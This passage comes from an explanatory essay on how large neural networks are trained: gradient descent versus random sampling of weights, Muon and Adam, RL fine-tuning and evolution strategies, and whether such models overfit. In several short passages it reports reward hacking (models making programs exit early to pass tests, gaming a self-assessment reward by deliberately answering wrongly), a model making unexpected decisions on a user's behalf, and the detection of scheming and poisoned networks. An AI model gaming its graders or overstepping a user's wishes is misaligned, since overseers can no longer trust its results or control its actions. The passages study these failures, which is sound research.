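2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically between three and nine, and measure the accuracies A′ and Q′ of the new network.
3. Move to the new network with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise stay put.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current cell by a factor f, which is about 2.718 at first.
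5. When the walk has visited all cells about equally often, replace f by its square root and continue with finer corrections.

Suppose one cell holds 1,000 networks and another holds 10. A walk that accepted every move would visit the first cell about 100 times as often as the second. But each visit to a cell raises the algorithm's estimate of its size, which makes the next move into it less likely. The visits even out only when the first estimate is about 100 times the second, which is the correct ratio. The algorithm can therefore compare cells whose sizes differ by many orders of magnitude without listing their networks.

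The calculation still takes a lot of computing time. Pakman and colleagues ran four or six walks at once, each on its own graphics processor and in its own range of accuracies, and let neighbouring walks exchange networks. The longest run took 645 hours, with nearly a billion steps for each walk. To save time, they covered only networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracies in a band about ten points wide around the most common value.

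The number of networks with no training errors fell steeply on both sides of one test accuracy, so random sampling would almost always produce a network close to it. For the base model on handwritten digits, that accuracy was 28.5 per cent with 30 training images, 66.6 with 300 and 75.0 with 600, compared with 10 for guessing. Full-batch gradient descent scored 58.7, 83.2 and 88.5 per cent. For every network, the table gives gradient descent's lead in percentage points, followed by the ratio of random sampling's errors to gradient descent's.

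| Images | Network | Lead, 30 examples | Lead, 300 examples | Lead, 600 examples | Error ratio, 30 examples | Error ratio, 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Digits | Deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Digits | Wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Clothing | Base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Clothing | Deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
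| Clothing | Wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data increase. With few examples, the networks that fit vary widely and gradient descent finds unusually good ones. With more examples, a typical fitting network is already fairly good. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang's group. A theorem in *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) is consistent with Pakman and colleagues' conclusion. If a smaller network can explain the data, the theorem bounds the error of random ReLU networks that fit the data by a quantity that shrinks as examples are added.

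One exception is the deeper network, where gradient descent's lead over random samples grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 digits. Gradient descent's scores for that network varied by about five points from run to run, so the increase may be noise. With small batches, the lead also grew slightly between 300 and 600 examples in three of the six cases. Full-batch training did better than small batches in 16 of the 18 comparisons, which is further evidence that random batches are not what prevents overfitting.

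The trend is less clear in the error ratios than in the leads. Both methods improve with more data, which leaves less room for a large gap between them. On clothing, random sampling narrowed the gap by either measure. On digits, it went from making about 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent to about twice as many. In all six cases, gradient descent with 300 examples beat random sampling with 600. The results therefore suggest that gradient descent's absolute advantage shrinks with more data, but they do not show that it would disappear with enough data.

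### How far the results reach

Pakman and colleagues caution that they did not aim to model large-scale training. Their largest network has 151,862 weights, each with two possible values, whereas frontier models have many billions of weights that can vary almost continuously. Extrapolating from one to the other is risky, especially since the effects of width and depth already differ between studies of small networks. Peleg and Hein found that extra width did not improve the results of random sampling, while Pakman and colleagues found a small improvement in five of six cases.

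The experiments also compare only networks that classify every training example correctly, a condition that large language models do not normally meet. Text often has several reasonable continuations, so a language model's training loss never reaches zero, and the model may see most of its training text only once. The closest equivalent would be to compare all the weights that reach the same low loss. The estimate for Pythia 31M gives an idea of how rare such weights are, but does not show how they typically behave on new text.

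Guess and Check, which samples at random from the weights that fit the training data, differs more from SGD than anything developers would use in practice. Even so, it usually produced networks with accuracy well above chance in these experiments, as long as the architecture favoured suitable functions. If this holds for large networks, AI trained without SGD would be more likely to be less accurate or need more data than to overfit completely. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence, though the evidence comes almost entirely from small networks and simple classification tasks.

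The same evidence has little bearing on scheming, because almost all of it concerns accuracy on examples like those in training. Scherlis and Belrose hope that estimates of volume could eventually help detect scheming and other hidden behaviour. They could tell the poisoned image network from the normal one using only training images on which the two behaved alike. But they had a normal network to compare it with, and for much of training the poisoned one had the larger volume. A developer without an honest copy of the model would not know what volume to expect.

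## How the leading AI systems are trained today

The comparisons between gradient descent and Guess and Check used small networks and mostly older optimisers. Since 2025, several companies that build very large open-weight models, which anyone can download, have moved to Muon, a newer variant of SGD. Their technical reports show how far it is still true that leading systems are trained with SGD. The reports also give the sizes of the models and their training sets, which help to settle whether classical overfitting is still the right worry.

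### Optimisers in published models

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced the Muon optimizer in 2024. A year later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version called MuonClip to pretrain a model with a trillion weights (*Kimi K2*, 2025). Zhipu AI also reports using Muon in *GLM-5* (2026), as does DeepSeek in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The table gives their figures in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

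| Model | Main optimiser | Weights | Weights active per token | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | MuonClip | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion |
| GLM-5 | Muon Split | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Muon, partly head-wise | 748 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion |

Each token passes through only a small part of these networks, which reduces the computation needed to run them. The DeepSeek total includes 196 billion weights in a lookup memory. Muon Split and head-wise Muon separately update each attention head, one of the parallel units a transformer uses to relate tokens to one another. Moonshot describes a similar method for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, on its product site (Kimi 2026).

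Muon does not train every part of these models, and a single model can combine three variants of SGD. DeepSeek-V4 uses AdamW, a form of Adam with weight decay, for the layer that turns tokens into numbers, the layer that makes the final prediction and the weights that rescale values between layers. In V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek's engineers replaced AdamW in those two layers, and in the lookup memory, with a rule that averages the gradients and then rescales the rows and columns of the result to roughly equal size. Adam would have needed much more memory there.

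Companies adopted Muon mainly for its speed. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) cites a finding that Muon reaches AdamW's final loss with about 52 per cent of the computation in models with billions of weights. DeepSeek's engineers mention faster convergence and more stable training. Moonshot's engineers write in *Kimi K2* that they also wanted an optimiser that learns more from each token, because high-quality human text is increasingly scarce. People likewise valued SGD for its speed, but would have dropped it if it had failed on held-out data.

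A company can publish a model's weights without disclosing how it trained the model. *Mistral 3*, by the French company Mistral AI, directs customers to a separate hub for technical documentation. NVIDIA's page on Mistral's 675-billion-weight model, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, lists the training data as undisclosed.

Closed laboratories, which sell access to their models but keep the weights, tend to disclose less. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT-4's size and training method from its 2023 technical report. It is therefore partly an inference, though a strong one, that these companies train with gradients. Some evidence comes from Anthropic's study of reward hacking, which used reinforcement learning on tasks from the company's own training. Open-weight models trained with Muon also perform nearly as well as closed ones. Moonshot measured 88.3 for Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench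 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, and cites OpenAI's published score of 88.8 for GPT 5.6 Sol. Nothing about the performance of closed models suggests that they need a different kind of training. It is much harder to guess which variant of SGD the closed laboratories use.

### From SGD to Adam and Muon

Plain SGD moves each weight by the learning rate times its gradient. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight and uses both:

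m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η·m/(√v + ε)

Here g is the weight's gradient on the current batch, so m tracks the average gradient and v the average squared gradient. The constants β₁ and β₂, often 0.9 and 0.95 in language models, set how far back the averages reach, and the tiny number ε prevents division by zero. Most implementations also correct both averages for starting at zero.

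Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 0.001 and another has a steady gradient of 10. SGD moves the second weight 10,000 times as far as the first, while Adam moves both by about the learning rate, η, at each step. If a weight's gradient keeps switching between +10 and −10, Adam's running average of the gradient, m, stays close to zero, so Adam hardly moves that weight.

Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix W, a grid with a row for each output and a column for each input. Each step works as follows:

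1. Add the batch gradient G to a running total M that gradually forgets old gradients: M ← μM + G, with μ slightly below 1.
2. Break M down into separate patterns, each of which links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs with a certain strength. Mathematicians call the strengths singular values.
3. Set every strength to 1 and call the result O.
4. Update the weights: W ← W − ηO.

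Suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs has a gradient with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). This gradient combines a shared pattern of strength 4, in which both inputs push both outputs the same way, with a contrast pattern of strength 2, in which the difference between the inputs drives the difference between the outputs. The optimisers weight these patterns differently on their first step.

| Optimiser | Rows of the update, before the learning rate | Shared pattern | Contrast pattern |
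|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 4 | 2 |
| Adam | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Adam's first step keeps only the sign of each gradient, which here removes the contrast pattern altogether. Muon gives the contrast pattern the same weight as the shared pattern.

Computing the patterns exactly would take too long in a large layer, so Muon approximates the result by repeated matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly. The simplest version of this method, called Newton–Schulz iteration, replaces each strength s with 1.5s − 0.5s³ in every round. Dividing the example's gradient by its overall size gives starting strengths of 0.89 and 0.45. After two rounds they are 0.9996 and 0.82, and after five both are within 0.0001 of 1.

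Adam and Muon count as variants of SGD because they use the data only through batch gradients, which backpropagation computes in the usual way. A small step along either update also lowers the loss on the batch, at least before old gradients enter the averages. The loss falls by η times the sum of the products of matching entries in the gradient and the update. In the example, that sum is 20 for SGD, 8 for Adam and 6 for Muon.

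*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* treats Muon as preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix before each step. Evolution strategies are not gradient descent because they estimate a good direction from the scores of randomly perturbed networks, without computing a gradient.

### Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs

Pretraining produces a model that predicts text, and developers then train it further. For GLM-5, Zhipu's engineers first extended the length of text the model could handle from 4,000 to 200,000 tokens. They then fine-tuned it on example answers and ran three rounds of reinforcement learning, one each for reasoning, acting as an agent and general use.

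After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's engineers used on-policy distillation, in which a model writes text and learns to match the probabilities a teacher model gives to that text. They write that they changed none of the algorithms in this phase for V4.1-Flash and focused on generating more data and tasks. The model card for Xiaomi's *MiMo V2.5 Pro* lists the same three stages, with several teacher models.

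Reinforcement learning at this stage still uses gradients. Suppose the task is to repair a program so that its tests pass. The model writes several attempts, a grader gives each one a reward, and a simple form of the update is

w ← w + η·A·∇log p(attempt)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the attempt and A is the attempt's reward minus the average reward of the group. If one of four attempts passes and earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.25. A is then 0.75 for the successful attempt and −0.25 for each of the others, so the update makes the successful attempt more likely and the failures less likely. Backpropagation runs through the network only. The grader can be an ordinary test suite that returns "pass" or "fail", since nobody has to differentiate it.

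Unlike in pretraining, the model writes its own training examples, so the examples change as the model does. If all four attempts fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

Held-out examples expose overfitting, but they can miss a different failure at this stage of training. A model that learns to fool a faulty grader can also fool it on held-out tasks, so its reward rises there too. In Anthropic's study, for example, models learned to make programs exit early, and that trick generalised. Showing that SGD avoids overfitting therefore offers little reassurance about this stage.

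Some side effects of training are less sinister. Kimi warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when it meets a minor problem or an unclear request, and attributes this to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks. No published experiment supports this explanation, but it fits the other evidence that the choice of training tasks affects a model's behaviour well outside those tasks.

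Muon's advantage in pretraining may not carry over to this stage. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* reports that one project found minor gains from using Muon after pretraining, while studies of fine-tuning found that switching to Muon can do harm if the model was pretrained with Adam. Another explanation for Muon's failures in reinforcement learning is that it amplifies noise. In the two-by-two example, Muon raised the weaker pattern to the strength of the stronger one. This helps if the weaker pattern carries information, but rewards from a handful of attempts are noisy, so many weak patterns in the resulting gradient may be due to chance.

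### Whether equal loss means equal generalisation

A language model sees most of its pretraining text only once, so models trained with different optimisers to the same training loss should do about equally well on new text of the same kind.

*Accelerating Muon with Spectral Residual Correction* (2026) tunes four versions of Muon separately and compares their loss on held-out text. The losses ranged from 2.7819 to 2.7859 on a model with 0.6 billion weights trained on 12 billion tokens, and from 3.1945 to 3.2210 on GPT-2-small. The GPT-2-small range amounts to a difference of less than 3 per cent in perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss). Such small differences are unsurprising because the four versions are closely related.

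Larger differences appear between AdamW and Muon at the same number of tokens. In *IMU-1* (2026), replacing AdamW with a version of Muon lowered a small model's training loss from 3.250 to 3.156. The model learned faster with Muon, but this does not show how the two optimizers would compare on new data if both had reached a training loss of 3.156.

The way Muon divides up a layer can affect what a model learns. *GLM-5* reports that updating attention heads separately raised a model's score on a programming test from 33.5 to 36.7, while its score on school mathematics fell from 46.2 to 45.0.

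Models with equal loss are more likely to behave differently on unusual input, where the optimiser's biases can have more effect. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) argue in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that Muon is faster because it lacks a useful bias towards simplicity. They analyse a simplified Muon on deep linear networks and on linear attention, a simplified form of the attention used in transformers. In these settings, plain gradient descent learns simple functions first and adds complexity in stages, pausing between them near saddle points, where the loss is almost flat. Muon avoids the saddle points and loses this progression from simple to complex functions.

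Suppose a two-layer linear network has to learn a strong pattern of strength 4 and a weak one of strength 1, and starts with strength 0.0001 in each. Under gradient descent with very small steps, its strength in both grows exponentially at first, but at four times the rate for the strong pattern. By the time the network has learned 99 per cent of the strong pattern, it has learned less than half a per cent of the weak one. If a developer stopped training then, the network would be simpler than one that fitted both patterns.

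Muon without momentum strengthens each pattern by the same amount at every step. When both reach strength 1, the network has learned all of the weak pattern but only a quarter of the strong one.

This matters if the weak patterns are accidents of the training set. Dragutinović and colleagues found that networks trained with Muon had difficulty learning structure shared by several tasks, and they warn that Muon may be prone to fitting spurious features. But a preference for simplicity does not always prevent this. In the experiment with coloured digits, the networks with the strongest preference for simple functions were the ones that relied on the colour.

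*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) is more favourable to Muon, as its title indicates. Both papers could be right, because the theory about simplicity compares Muon with plain gradient descent, whereas Muon is replacing Adam. Adam may already be less biased towards simplicity than plain gradient descent, as Scherlis and Belrose suggested.

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers pay too much attention to an optimiser's speed. The loss of a neural network has many low points, and different optimisers can reach different ones. The paper calls for researchers to study the biases of existing optimisers and design new ones that favour solutions with desirable properties.

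Belrose and Pope's low estimate of the probability of scheming relies partly on the inductive bias of networks trained with gradients, and much of the evidence about that bias comes from plain SGD and Adam. If transformative AI is trained with Muon or a successor, the premise that it is trained with SGD will still be true, but it will give their estimate less support until someone checks whether the same bias is present.

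### Parameters, tokens and memorisation

The classical warning about overfitting concerned models with more parameters than data points. The ResNet-18 that Huang and colleagues trained had about five parameters for every photograph.

Kimi K2 has a trillion weights, and its developers trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, or 15.5 tokens per weight. The ratio is about 38 for GLM-5 and 60 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. According to Xiaomi, MiMo-V2.5-Pro has 1.02 trillion weights and was trained on 27 trillion tokens, a ratio of about 26. All four models have more training tokens than weights, so they do not meet the condition that made overfitting seem inevitable.

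Counting tokens overstates how much independent data there is, because the words of a text depend on one another and passages can repeat. Storage capacity gives a better check on whether such a model could act as a lookup table. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues estimated, from experiments with much smaller models, that a language model can store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate Kimi K2, which had 15.5 training tokens per weight, could store about 0.23 bits per token. The 0.6-billion-weight model in the comparison of Muon versions had a loss of about 2.78, so encoding the held-out text with it would take about 4 bits per token. A better model would need fewer bits, but hardly as few as 0.23. So Kimi K2 almost certainly cannot have memorised its whole training set, and it must have learned regularities to predict it well.

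Language models memorise parts of their training data. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026), the independent writer Gwern Branwen says that a model such as GPT-3 can memorise whole pages after seeing them once, and that larger models memorise more. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that models reproduce more of their training text when they are larger and when passages are repeated more often. Memorising a page is not overfitting if the model also predicts new pages well, and the largest models both memorise more and predict new text better.

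Repeating a small part of the training data many times can harm a model, but a few passes over the whole dataset are fairly safe. Danny Hernandez and colleagues showed in 2022 that repeating 0.1 per cent of the data a hundred times could make a model with 800 million weights perform only as well as one half its size. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over a whole dataset were almost as good as the same amount of new text, and that the benefit faded after that.

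Developers may have to repeat more of their training text in future. Moonshot's engineers already chose Muon and generated synthetic text to get more out of their best data. If models keep growing while the supply of good text does not, there will be fewer training tokens per weight, and the classical worry about overfitting will become relevant again. It may already be relevant in fine-tuning, where the datasets are much smaller.

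### A proposal for very large networks and little data

Gwern proposes deliberately pushing training into this regime by building networks with more than 10 trillion weights, possibly more than 100 trillion, and training them on only about 100 million words, chosen for quality and variety. A network with 100 trillion weights would have a million weights for every word. Nobody has tested the idea at anything like this scale, and he presents it as speculation.

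The proposal draws on grokking, which researchers have seen in small networks learning arithmetic. These networks first memorise their training examples and fail on new ones. After much more training, they sometimes start getting new ones right too, particularly if weight decay keeps their weights small. Gwern's explanation is that the memorising solution occupies a narrow region of weight space and the general algorithm a wide one, so a network that keeps moving will eventually leave the narrow region and settle in the wide one. This explanation is close to the volume hypothesis.

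He would raise and lower the learning rate in cycles. High rates would push the network out of its current solution, which he calls catapulting, and low rates would let it settle into a better one. The loss would jump at the start of each cycle, and performance on new data would stay poor until late in training. He expects the finished network to retain little of its training text but to generalise far more robustly than current models, much as people do.

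He suggests trying the idea first on arithmetic. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1 per cent of problems and look for a training schedule that makes errors on them fall faster as training increases, even if the network is worse on average at first. This test would be useful because, without it, people could blame any failure of the proposal on stopping training too soon.

The existing evidence gives Gwern's idea limited support. Grokking is well established in small arithmetic tasks, but Gwern considers it impossibly expensive to train a model like GPT-3 to zero error and then wait for the effect. He also recommends deep, narrow networks because he thinks wide ones memorise more. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, SGD did better with wider networks but not with deeper ones, though the training sets were tiny.

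Gwern also hopes that a catapulted model trained on moral writing would acquire real values instead of a collection of tricks. Even if the model generalised as well as he expects, acquiring real values would be a separate step, because a thorough understanding of human values helps a system predict what people approve of whether or not it shares those values.

The method would still be a variant of SGD, so it would satisfy the SGD premise. But past success in training models with a trillion weights on many trillions of tokens would be weak evidence about whether such a network would overfit. Pakman and colleagues found that gradient descent outperformed random sampling most when data were scarcest, so the choice of optimiser and learning rate would probably matter more for this network than for current models.

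## Training neural networks without backpropagation

Developers used backpropagation to train Kimi K2, GLM-5 and the other large models whose training they have described. Several methods can train the same kinds of network without backpropagation. The most developed are evolution strategies, which researchers have used since 2025 to fine-tune language models with billions of weights. If developers switched to such a method, the premise that transformative AI will be trained with SGD could be false even though the architecture, and any protection it gives against overfitting, stayed the same.

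### How evolution strategies work

Evolution strategies need only a score F(w) for a network with weights w, such as the share of problems it solves. Each step works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the network and add random noise to their weights. Copy i has weights w + σεᵢ, where each entry of εᵢ comes from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the size of the noise.
2. Run every copy on the same problems and record its score.
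3. Standardise the scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread, which gives zᵢ for copy i.
4. Update the weights: w ← w + (α/N) Σ zᵢεᵢ, where α sets the step size.

The method moves the weights towards the copies that score above average and away from the others. Unlike natural selection, it then discards all the copies, even the best ones.

Before the scores are standardised, the average update points along a gradient, although the computer never calculates one. Let J(w) = E[F(w + σε)], the average score of networks near w. For a single weight, u = w + σε has a normal density p(u) with mean w and standard deviation σ, so

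J(w) = ∫ F(u) p(u) du

Here w appears only as the mean of p. The derivative of a normal density with respect to its mean is p(u)(u − w)/σ², and u − w = σε, so

J′(w) = ∫ F(u) p(u) (u − w)/σ² du = E[F(w + σε)ε]/σ

The same holds for each weight in a larger network, which gives

∇E[F(w + σε)] = E[F(w + σε)ε]/σ

The right-hand side contains only scores and noise, so averaging it over random copies gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the gradient of J, where J is a smoothed version of the score.

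For the model with a single weight of 1, an input of 2 and a correct answer of 6, the score can be minus the squared error. With σ = 0.1 and noise of +1 and −1, the copies have weights 1.1 and 0.9 and score −14.44 and −17.64. The estimated slope is (−14.44 + 17.64)/(2 × 0.1) = 16, the same as calculus gives. A learning rate of 0.05 then raises the weight to 1.8, as SGD did.

Smoothing also makes it possible to train on pass-or-fail scores. Suppose the score is 1 if the weight is above 3 and 0 otherwise. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so it doesn't show which way to change the weight. The smoothed score J(w) is the chance that a copy lands above 3, which does change gradually with w. With σ = 0.1, that chance is 16 per cent at w = 2.9, and its slope there is 2.4. At w = 2, practically no copy passes, so evolution strategies have no useful slope to follow either. Reinforcement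 learning deals with the same problem by randomising the network's outputs instead of its weights.

The drawback is that the gradient estimate is noisy, because each copy returns a single number, while backpropagation finds a slope for every weight. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) calculates the error for a score that is locally linear. For a matrix of m × n weights, the expected squared error is (mn + 1)/N times the squared length of the gradient, where N is the number of noise directions. With 30 noise directions and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the error is about 750 times as long as the gradient.

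### Fine-tuning language models

Despite this noise, gradient-free fine-tuning works on large models. In 2023 Sadhika Malladi and colleagues introduced MeZO, which scores two copies of the model per step, w + σε and w − σε, and used it to fine-tune models with up to 66 billion weights. Such methods are called zeroth-order because they use the value of the score but not its slope. They need little more memory than running the model, since they store nothing for a backward pass.

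*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied evolution strategies to seven Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using 30 copies of the model per step. Earlier work on far smaller networks had used more than a thousand. The main task was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 950 = 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on average, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that use backpropagation. In most cases, evolution strategies reached the accuracy of reinforcement learning with less than 20 per cent as many evaluations of training examples.

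Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* and got a different result. The table gives Countdown accuracy in per cent for the two models both groups tested, using the better of Qiu and colleagues' GRPO results for each model.

| Model | Method | Qiu and colleagues | Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Evolution strategies | 37.3 | 53.0 |
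| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | GRPO | 14.8 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Evolution strategies | 16.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | GRPO | 14.5 | 37.6 |

The results differ mostly on GRPO, which did two to four times as well in the replication. A weak GRPO baseline therefore probably explains much of the large lead that Qiu and colleagues reported, although the two groups' test procedures may also differ. Abdi and colleagues found GRPO ahead in seven of the eight combinations of four tasks and two models, usually by less than five points.

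Evolution strategies can still outperform GRPO when given enough computation. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on arithmetic, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension, using 200 training prompts for each subject. After 300 steps, evolution strategies scored 1.5 to 5.2 points higher than GRPO on new questions in all four subjects, but used about 11 times as much computation. After 100 steps, they scored higher in three subjects and used 3.7 times as much computation.

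*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng et al., 2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO, giving both equal computation. GRPO produced a larger improvement in the chance of a correct answer on the first attempt. Evolution strategies did better when a model had 16 or 32 attempts and needed only one correct answer. On those measures, GRPO often left a model worse than before training, apparently because the model concentrated on a narrower range of solutions.

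### Drift and forgetting

A model can do well on new examples of the task it is learning and still lose older abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best. The HellaSwag score stayed stable when they trained the model with GRPO.

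Hoy and colleagues explain why this could happen. Most directions in weight space hardly affect the score on the training task, so nothing corrects the noise that evolution strategies add in those directions. The weights then take a random walk. After T steps in a network with d weights, the expected squared distance from the start is

α²Td/N

With α = 0.00075, 30 copies, 100 steps and 4.02 billion weights, the formula gives a distance of about 87. The measured distance was 87.3, so nearly all of the movement was noise. The distance for GRPO was 1.0.

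Most of this drift did no harm on the trained tasks. Networks partway between the GRPO and evolution strategies solutions performed about as well as either. But after training on all four subjects in turn, the evolution strategies model had dropped from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the GRPO model had risen to 78.3. On a test of following instructions, the evolution strategies model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3.

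Ba and colleagues dispute that drift causes forgetting. They found that a small share of the weight changes, the larger ones, accounted for the improvement on the trained task, and that models largely kept their other abilities under suitable settings. They attribute the earlier results to overfitting on small training sets. Small training sets may well have contributed, since both earlier studies used 200 examples per task. But overfitting in the usual sense would lower accuracy on new examples of the trained task, and neither study reports such a drop. Forgetting seems at least partly a separate problem, which a test set drawn from the training task would not reveal.

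### Reward hacking

Qiu and colleagues also claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking. They rewarded a Qwen model with 7 billion weights for answers close in length to the shortest correct answer, without checking whether the answers were right. When trained with GRPO, the model sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless the researchers added a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model. With evolution strategies, it did not do this in four runs per setting, even without the penalty.

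Their explanation is that evolution strategies optimise the average score of many slightly perturbed copies of a network. A trick that works only at one precise setting of the weights scores badly on average, because most of the copies lose it. This is plausible, but averaging offers no protection against tricks that survive small changes to the weights.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used evolution strategies to train models to judge whether they know the answer to a trivia question. A model rewarded only for accurate self-assessment can earn that reward by deliberately answering every question wrongly and always claiming ignorance. This strategy is simple enough that it would probably survive small changes to the model's weights. The researchers prevented it by also rewarding correct answers, so that a deliberate mistake never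 increased the total reward.

With this reward, agreement between the 3-billion-weight Qwen model's self-assessments and its actual performance rose from 62.7 to 69.6 per cent. The improvement carried over to other datasets and languages, although this training used only English. Evolution strategies therefore produced a change that generalised well beyond the training examples, but the researchers still had to design the reward carefully. A model that passes tests by making its program exit early might also keep doing so after small changes to its weights.

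### Larger populations and training from scratch

Giving every copy its own noise for every weight is slow, because the computer has to generate or load a full set of noise for each copy. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows et al., 2025) avoids this with a method called EGGROLL. In its simplest form, EGGROLL draws one random number for each row of a weight matrix (a list a) and one for each column (a list b), then multiplies a weight's row and column numbers to get its noise. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix then needs 8,192 random numbers per copy instead of 16.8 million. All the copies share the main weights W, so a layer turns an input x into Wx + σa(b·x), where σ sets the size of the noise and the second term takes little extra computation. With large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster for models with billions of weights.

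Kaya and Hashemi calculate that, for a matrix of this size, the simpler noise raises the variance of the estimate by only 0.098 per cent. They also reduced the number of copies EGGROLL has to run for each noise direction from two to one. Given equal time, their version did significantly better in 11 of 14 fine-tuning comparisons and significantly worse in none. The models had up to 14 billion weights.

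All these language models were first trained with gradients, but Sarkar and colleagues also used evolution strategies to train one from random weights. It was a small recurrent network, which reads text one character at a time and carries a summary forward. Its weights were whole numbers between roughly −127 and 127, which suits evolution strategies because they do not need smooth changes. With 1,048,576 copies per step, the model reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte on held-out text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer with the same number of layers and the same width, trained with backpropagation and plain SGD.

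This is the best evidence that evolution strategies can learn language from scratch without overfitting, but it does not show they can compete with current methods. The two networks had different architectures, and transformers usually train much better with Adam than with plain SGD. Evolution strategies also needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours. Large language models reach less than 1 bit per byte on similar text. A population of two did much worse than larger ones, which suggests that methods like MeZO suit fine-tuning but not pretraining.

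### What would keep evolution strategies from overfitting

Much of the protection in fine-tuning comes from starting with a pretrained model. Such a model can often almost do the task already, so a small change in a few important directions is enough, and the model keeps most of what it learned from gradient training. Success at fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about whether evolution strategies could replace gradients altogether.

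Evolution strategies also take in little information about the training set. Given the random seeds, the final weights depend on the training problems only through the scores. A run of 100 steps with 30 copies per step uses 3,000 scores. If each score is the number of correct answers to 200 problems, it carries at most 7.7 bits, so the whole run takes in at most about 23,000 bits. That is too little to memorise a million answers, but it is 115 bits for each of the 200 problems, which is enough to store a short answer. This limit alone therefore does not guarantee good performance on new problems.

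Smoothing may also help evolution strategies avoid solutions like Huang and colleagues' poisoned networks, because slightly altered copies of those networks score badly.

If the architecture stays the same, its bias does too, and the experiments on random networks still apply. Evolution strategies improve weights gradually from the usual starting points, which is a reason to expect them to generalise better than Guess and Check.

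The evidence about the implicit bias of gradient descent carries over less completely. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the average update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of weights d grows, provided the noise scale σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. For 4 billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.000016, and Hoy and colleagues used a much larger σ of 0.0015. Because the theorem only describes the limit as d grows, this comparison doesn't settle whether their updates departed from the gradient.

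Random drift weakens the bias further. In the earlier linear model with two weights, gradient descent from (0, 0) predicted 4 for the new input because it never moved at right angles to the training input. Evolution strategies also move in that direction, and training doesn't correct these movements because they don't change the training score. After 1,000 steps with α = 0.05 and 30 copies, the random-walk formula implies that the prediction would typically be off by about 0.4. Larger populations would reduce the error, and weight decay would shrink the drift towards zero.

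### The forward-forward algorithm

A local learning rule lets each layer of a network adjust its weights without an error signal from later layers. Geoffrey Hinton proposed one such rule, the forward-forward algorithm, in 2022. It replaces the forward and backward passes of backpropagation with two forward passes, one on real examples and one on false ones. For image classification, a real example is an image with its correct label written into a few of the pixels, and a false one has a wrong label.

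Each layer calculates its "goodness", the sum of the squares of its outputs y₁, y₂ and so on, and converts it into a probability that the example is real:

P(real) = 1/(1 + e^(−(Σyⱼ² − θ)))

where θ is a threshold. The layer adjusts its own weights to raise this probability for real examples and lower it for false ones. It then rescales its outputs to a standard length before passing them on, so that the next layer cannot simply read off the goodness and has to find patterns of its own. To classify a new image, the network tries every label and chooses the one with the highest total goodness.

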